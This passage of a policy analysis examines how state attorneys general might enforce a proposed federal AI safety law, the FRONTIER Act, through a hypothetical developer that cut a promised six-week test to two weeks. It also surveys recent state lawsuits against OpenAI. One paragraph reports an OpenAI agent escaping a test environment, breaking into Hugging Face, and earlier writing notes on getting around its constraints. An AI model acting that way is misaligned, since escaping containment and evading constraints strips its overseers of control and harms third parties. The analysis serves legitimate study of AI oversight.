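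Oregon and Ohio disagree about what the duty to comply requires, as well as about the penalty. Oregon reads it as requiring a developer to do what its framework describes. Ohio would let the developer do something else as long as it publishes a reason within 30 days, so Halyard could have legally shortened the test by posting its note a month earlier. Oregon seems to have the better argument, because Ohio's reading would make the duty rather weak. Oregon's reading would require a developer with a better test to update its framework before using the test, but that is a small burden.

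A similar dispute arose in California in early 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected that interpretation but called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. The complaint was about SB 53, which California's attorney general enforces. Under the FRONTIER Act, any opted-in state could take up such a complaint and might argue that the clarification was itself a material modification.

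### If Halyard settles

Halyard would probably rather settle than risk $100 million over a test that found nothing. Suppose it pays twenty states, including Oregon and Ohio, a total of $10 million, and agrees to run every test for its full stated length and to warn those states before changing a test. Georgia doesn't join the settlement, but Ohio does, even though the terms follow Oregon's reading, because it gets money for little effort.

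The promises bind only Halyard, but other developers' lawyers would probably advise their clients to treat the test lengths in their own frameworks as minimums. Some developers might also start notifying attorneys general of changes in advance, which the bill doesn't require. If later settlements also required advance notice, as several HIPAA settlements required multi-factor authentication, enforcers might come to expect it.

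Georgia's reading would have no influence on any of this. An attorney general who sees no violation has nothing to settle.

### If the federal government takes over

The US Attorney General could sue Halyard, which would pause the state cases on the same violations, though it isn't clear how much would pause. If the federal complaint covered only the late note, Ohio's case would stop. Oregon could argue that its case should continue because breaking a promise and failing to explain it are separate violations, even though both involve the same test.

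Suppose the federal complaint covers both, and Halyard settles it for $2 million and a promise to post its explanations on time. Other developers would conclude that they can shorten a test if they explain it promptly, which is Ohio's reading. They couldn't rely on that for long, because a new administration could adopt Oregon's reading, much as the CFPB kept changing its position on "abusive". Federal law generally allows five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a developer that shortened its tests under one US Attorney General could face a suit from the next.

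Oregon might also be able to sue under its consumer protection law. The pause applies only to cases under the Act, and the bill in the U.S. House would let states keep enforcing general laws that don't target AI developers. Oregon could accuse Halyard of misleading the public about its testing. Halyard would reply that the state was using a general law to create a new AI duty. If a court disagreed, Oregon could still challenge Halyard's conduct under state law after a federal takeover stopped the dispute over the federal duty.

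If the US Attorney General stayed out, other developers would learn little from that, because the federal government might agree with Oregon, agree with Georgia, or lack the staff for another case.

### If a judge decides

Suppose Halyard fights the case, and two years later a judge rules that a developer must keep every specific promise in its framework unless it first changes the published text. The judge counts 100 days of violation but sets the penalty at $50,000 a day, for a total of $5 million.

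Other judges who found the judge's reading of "comply" persuasive could apply it to any framework. The finding that two weeks of testing fell short of the promised six would matter much less, because each developer writes its own framework. Hospitals can learn something about their own duty from a ruling that another hospital should have encrypted its laptops, but a developer that had never promised six weeks of testing would learn nothing from this finding about how long it must test.

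Losing would also hurt Halyard more than winning would protect it. A win would not stop another state from trying the same argument before a different judge, but after a loss, other states could ask their judges to treat that ruling as binding on Halyard, which federal courts sometimes allow.

Rather than wait two years, Oregon could ask a judge to order Halyard to withdraw the model until the experts finished. Even an order limited to one group of users could have national effects. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone rather than risk breaking the order.

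### Why developers might write vaguer frameworks

Suppose a rival called Corvid also tests its model for two weeks, but its framework promises only "testing appropriate to the model's capabilities". Halyard is much easier to sue, because an attorney general can compare its framework with its public report and find the mismatch in an afternoon. The same office would need experts and confidential records to show that two weeks was inappropriate for Corvid's model.

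Corvid's vague promise gives a state more to argue about but makes the case much more expensive to argue. For an office with no AI specialists, the expense probably matters more. State enforcement could therefore concentrate on broken promises, and developers with the most detailed promises would be the easiest targets. After the Halyard case, a sensible lawyer would advise other developers to delete the numbers from their frameworks. The public would then know less about how developers test, and auditors would have less to check.

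The bill has some protection against this. Commerce must set minimum requirements for frameworks, and it could require each framework to state who will run a test, for how long, and what result would delay a release. For very large developers, the IVO must also assess whether the framework itself is adequate, so it could list vagueness as a deficiency. Smaller developers have no IVO, so their protection would depend largely on how specific Commerce's minimums were.

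A precise framework also helps a developer show customers and regulators that it takes safety seriously. Some developers would keep their numerical commitments for that reason, though perhaps less demanding ones than they could meet.

### Whose methods would define good practice?

An organization that wants an IVO license must give Commerce a plan listing its benchmarks, metrics and methods. Suppose an approved plan includes a six-week test for cyberattacks. A state could then cite that test as evidence of "widely-accepted" practice, even against a developer too small to need an IVO. An attorney general with no AI specialists would find this much easier than designing a standard. What the duty requires in practice might then come from a private organization's license application.

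IVOs have reasons to be both strict and lenient. An IVO can lose its license for missing a serious problem, which encourages it to list every possible deficiency. But developers choose and pay their IVOs, and can leave one that finds too many problems. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury by willful misconduct. If one IVO required six weeks of testing and another required two, a state could argue for six, and a developer could answer that Commerce had approved both.

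States would see less of the IVO's work than Commerce. They would receive its assessment reports, but probably in redacted form. Within 30 days of a report, the developer must also give Commerce a document saying whether the IVO thinks the developer has followed its framework. The bill doesn't entitle states to that document, which would have been useful in the Halyard dispute. A state that thinks an IVO report has too many redactions can ask Commerce to review them, and Commerce has 30 days to decide. The bill has no similar review for the annual audit reports under section 4.

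A state can demand documents as evidence only after it sues, so it must decide whether to sue without seeing them. Even so, the bill gives states more information for that decision than California's law, SB 53, does. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

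The states that opted in might not be typical. An attorney general who wants to sue developers has a reason to join, while a state like Georgia might never join. But states that opt in would also receive confidential incident reports, so a state with no plans to sue might join just to see them.

### What attorneys general already do about AI

There is no shared federal AI safety standard for states to enforce yet, so their current cases rest on other laws. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. It named five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman, and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The ten counts cover violations of Florida's consumer protection statute, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* adds that Florida accuses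 OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. The federal law COPPA also requires that consent, but both accounts describe only claims under Florida law.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14, each in its own state court and under its own consumer protection law. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These cases can't show whether attorneys general would interpret a single AI law the same way, because if Iowa won and Idaho lost, the difference might come from their statutes.

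The states' lawsuits against OpenAI resemble the Halyard dispute in one respect. The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August. They told the company to preserve its records and said it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

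They also told OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could run them safely. Halyard cut short the same kind of test, so one group of states could object to a test that another group insists on. A developer might satisfy both groups by running the full test in a more secure environment, but not simply by testing more.

The July incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model. States might still have disagreed about when the 72-hour deadline began. The fifteen attorneys general say OpenAI learned of the escape only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. But they also list earlier warning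 signs, such as notes in which an agent described how to get around OpenAI's constraints, and a strict state might count the 72 hours from those notes.

In September, a second group of states asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols", including federal oversight of safety testing. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) counts 23 states, though it names 24. Nearly all of their attorneys general are Democrats, and only Oklahoma's had also signed the August letter. The two letters together cover 38 states. The groups divide almost entirely by party, but both want tighter control of AI developers. If states split into blocs over a federal AI law, the split may not be between a strict party and a lenient one.

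### More state power, or none?

In a November 2025 letter sent by the National Association of Attorneys General, 36 attorneys general (32 from states, the rest from territories and the District of Columbia) urged Congress to reject any moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that it would stop states from responding quickly to new risks. Letitia James of New York, who helped lead the effort, said every state should be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations", Carrier Management (2025) reported. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". For people who hold this view, the power to enforce a federal rule doesn't make up for losing the power to write a stricter one.

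In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Colorado's attorney general argued that the best framework would preempt state rules in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce uniform federal ones. He would accept that exchange if the federal rules were strong enough. He had earlier given the Dodd-Frank Act as a model for privacy law. He doesn't discuss in the letter what should happen if two attorneys general interpret the uniform rule differently, which is understandable because they rarely have under the Dodd-Frank Act.

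Technology companies mostly complain that state laws differ. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards instead, but a company could want those and still accept state enforcement. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once lobbied against. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that a tougher law might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

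The argument for giving states no role is that many enforcers could recreate the patchwork under a single law. There are few developers, their models raise national security questions, and judging a model takes specialists that most states don't have. If the duty were vague and the federal agency competent, a single enforcer would probably produce clearer law. But the agency may not have the staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that without federal workers to pursue violations, "it's just words on paper". Weak enforcement could also lead to an AI catastrophe, which would be much worse than the four weeks of unnecessary testing that strict enforcement might cause. That seems a good reason to keep states involved and limit the confusion in other ways.

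### Changes that could narrow the disagreement

The easiest change would be to decide the Halyard question in advance. Congress could say that a developer must update its framework before departing from it, or tell Commerce to define "comply with", as the July bill already does for "material modification". Judges everywhere would have to apply a valid definition, and the COPPA record suggests that states would mostly follow it. But a lax Commerce Department could weaken the duty for every enforcer at once. A detailed definition could also become outdated, though the bill requires Commerce to review its framework regulations every year.

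A safe harbour would protect a developer that took certain steps. COPPA has one for companies that follow industry guidelines the FTC has approved, but the July bill has none for developers. Congress could bar penalties against a developer that announced a shortened test before release and got its IVO to agree in writing. Halyard would then have had less reason to regret writing "six weeks". But developers might look for IVOs that agree too easily, so states should still be able to ask a court to order more testing.

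Sending every case to one court would prevent conflicting rulings. The bill already sends most disputes over emergency orders to a court in Washington, D.C. But a lawsuit there would be expensive for a small state office. And if the court misread the law, its mistake would apply nationwide, with no second court to question it. Congress could let states sue in their own states and send only the appeals to one court, as it does with nearly all patent appeals. This would cost states less and still produce one reading of the law, but it wouldn't affect disputes that settle.

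Pausing a state's case while a federal case is pending saves a developer from defending the same case twice, but the federal government could use the pause to stall the state's case. Congress could keep most of the benefit by ending the pause if the federal case makes no progress within six months. It should also say whether the pause ends when the federal government settles.

Under a lead-state system, one attorney general would investigate each developer on behalf of all the opted-in states. The states could share the cost of technical experts, and the developer would face one set of demands. Congress could probably require this arrangement as a condition of suing under the Act. If the lead went to the developer's home state, California would lead many of the most important cases, and voters elsewhere would depend on its judgment. The states could instead choose a leader for each case and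 overrule it by vote, as European privacy authorities can, but the developer's next release could come before the vote was finished.

Binding federal opinions would give developers the fastest answers. Halyard could have asked Commerce before the release whether it could stop after two weeks, and the reply would have bound every enforcer. But if Commerce approved a weak test, no state could object, which would defeat much of the purpose of having state enforcers. A limited version seems better, in which a developer that told Commerce the whole truth and followed its advice would owe no penalty for that period, but a state could still persuade a judge that the advice was wrong and get an order covering future conduct.
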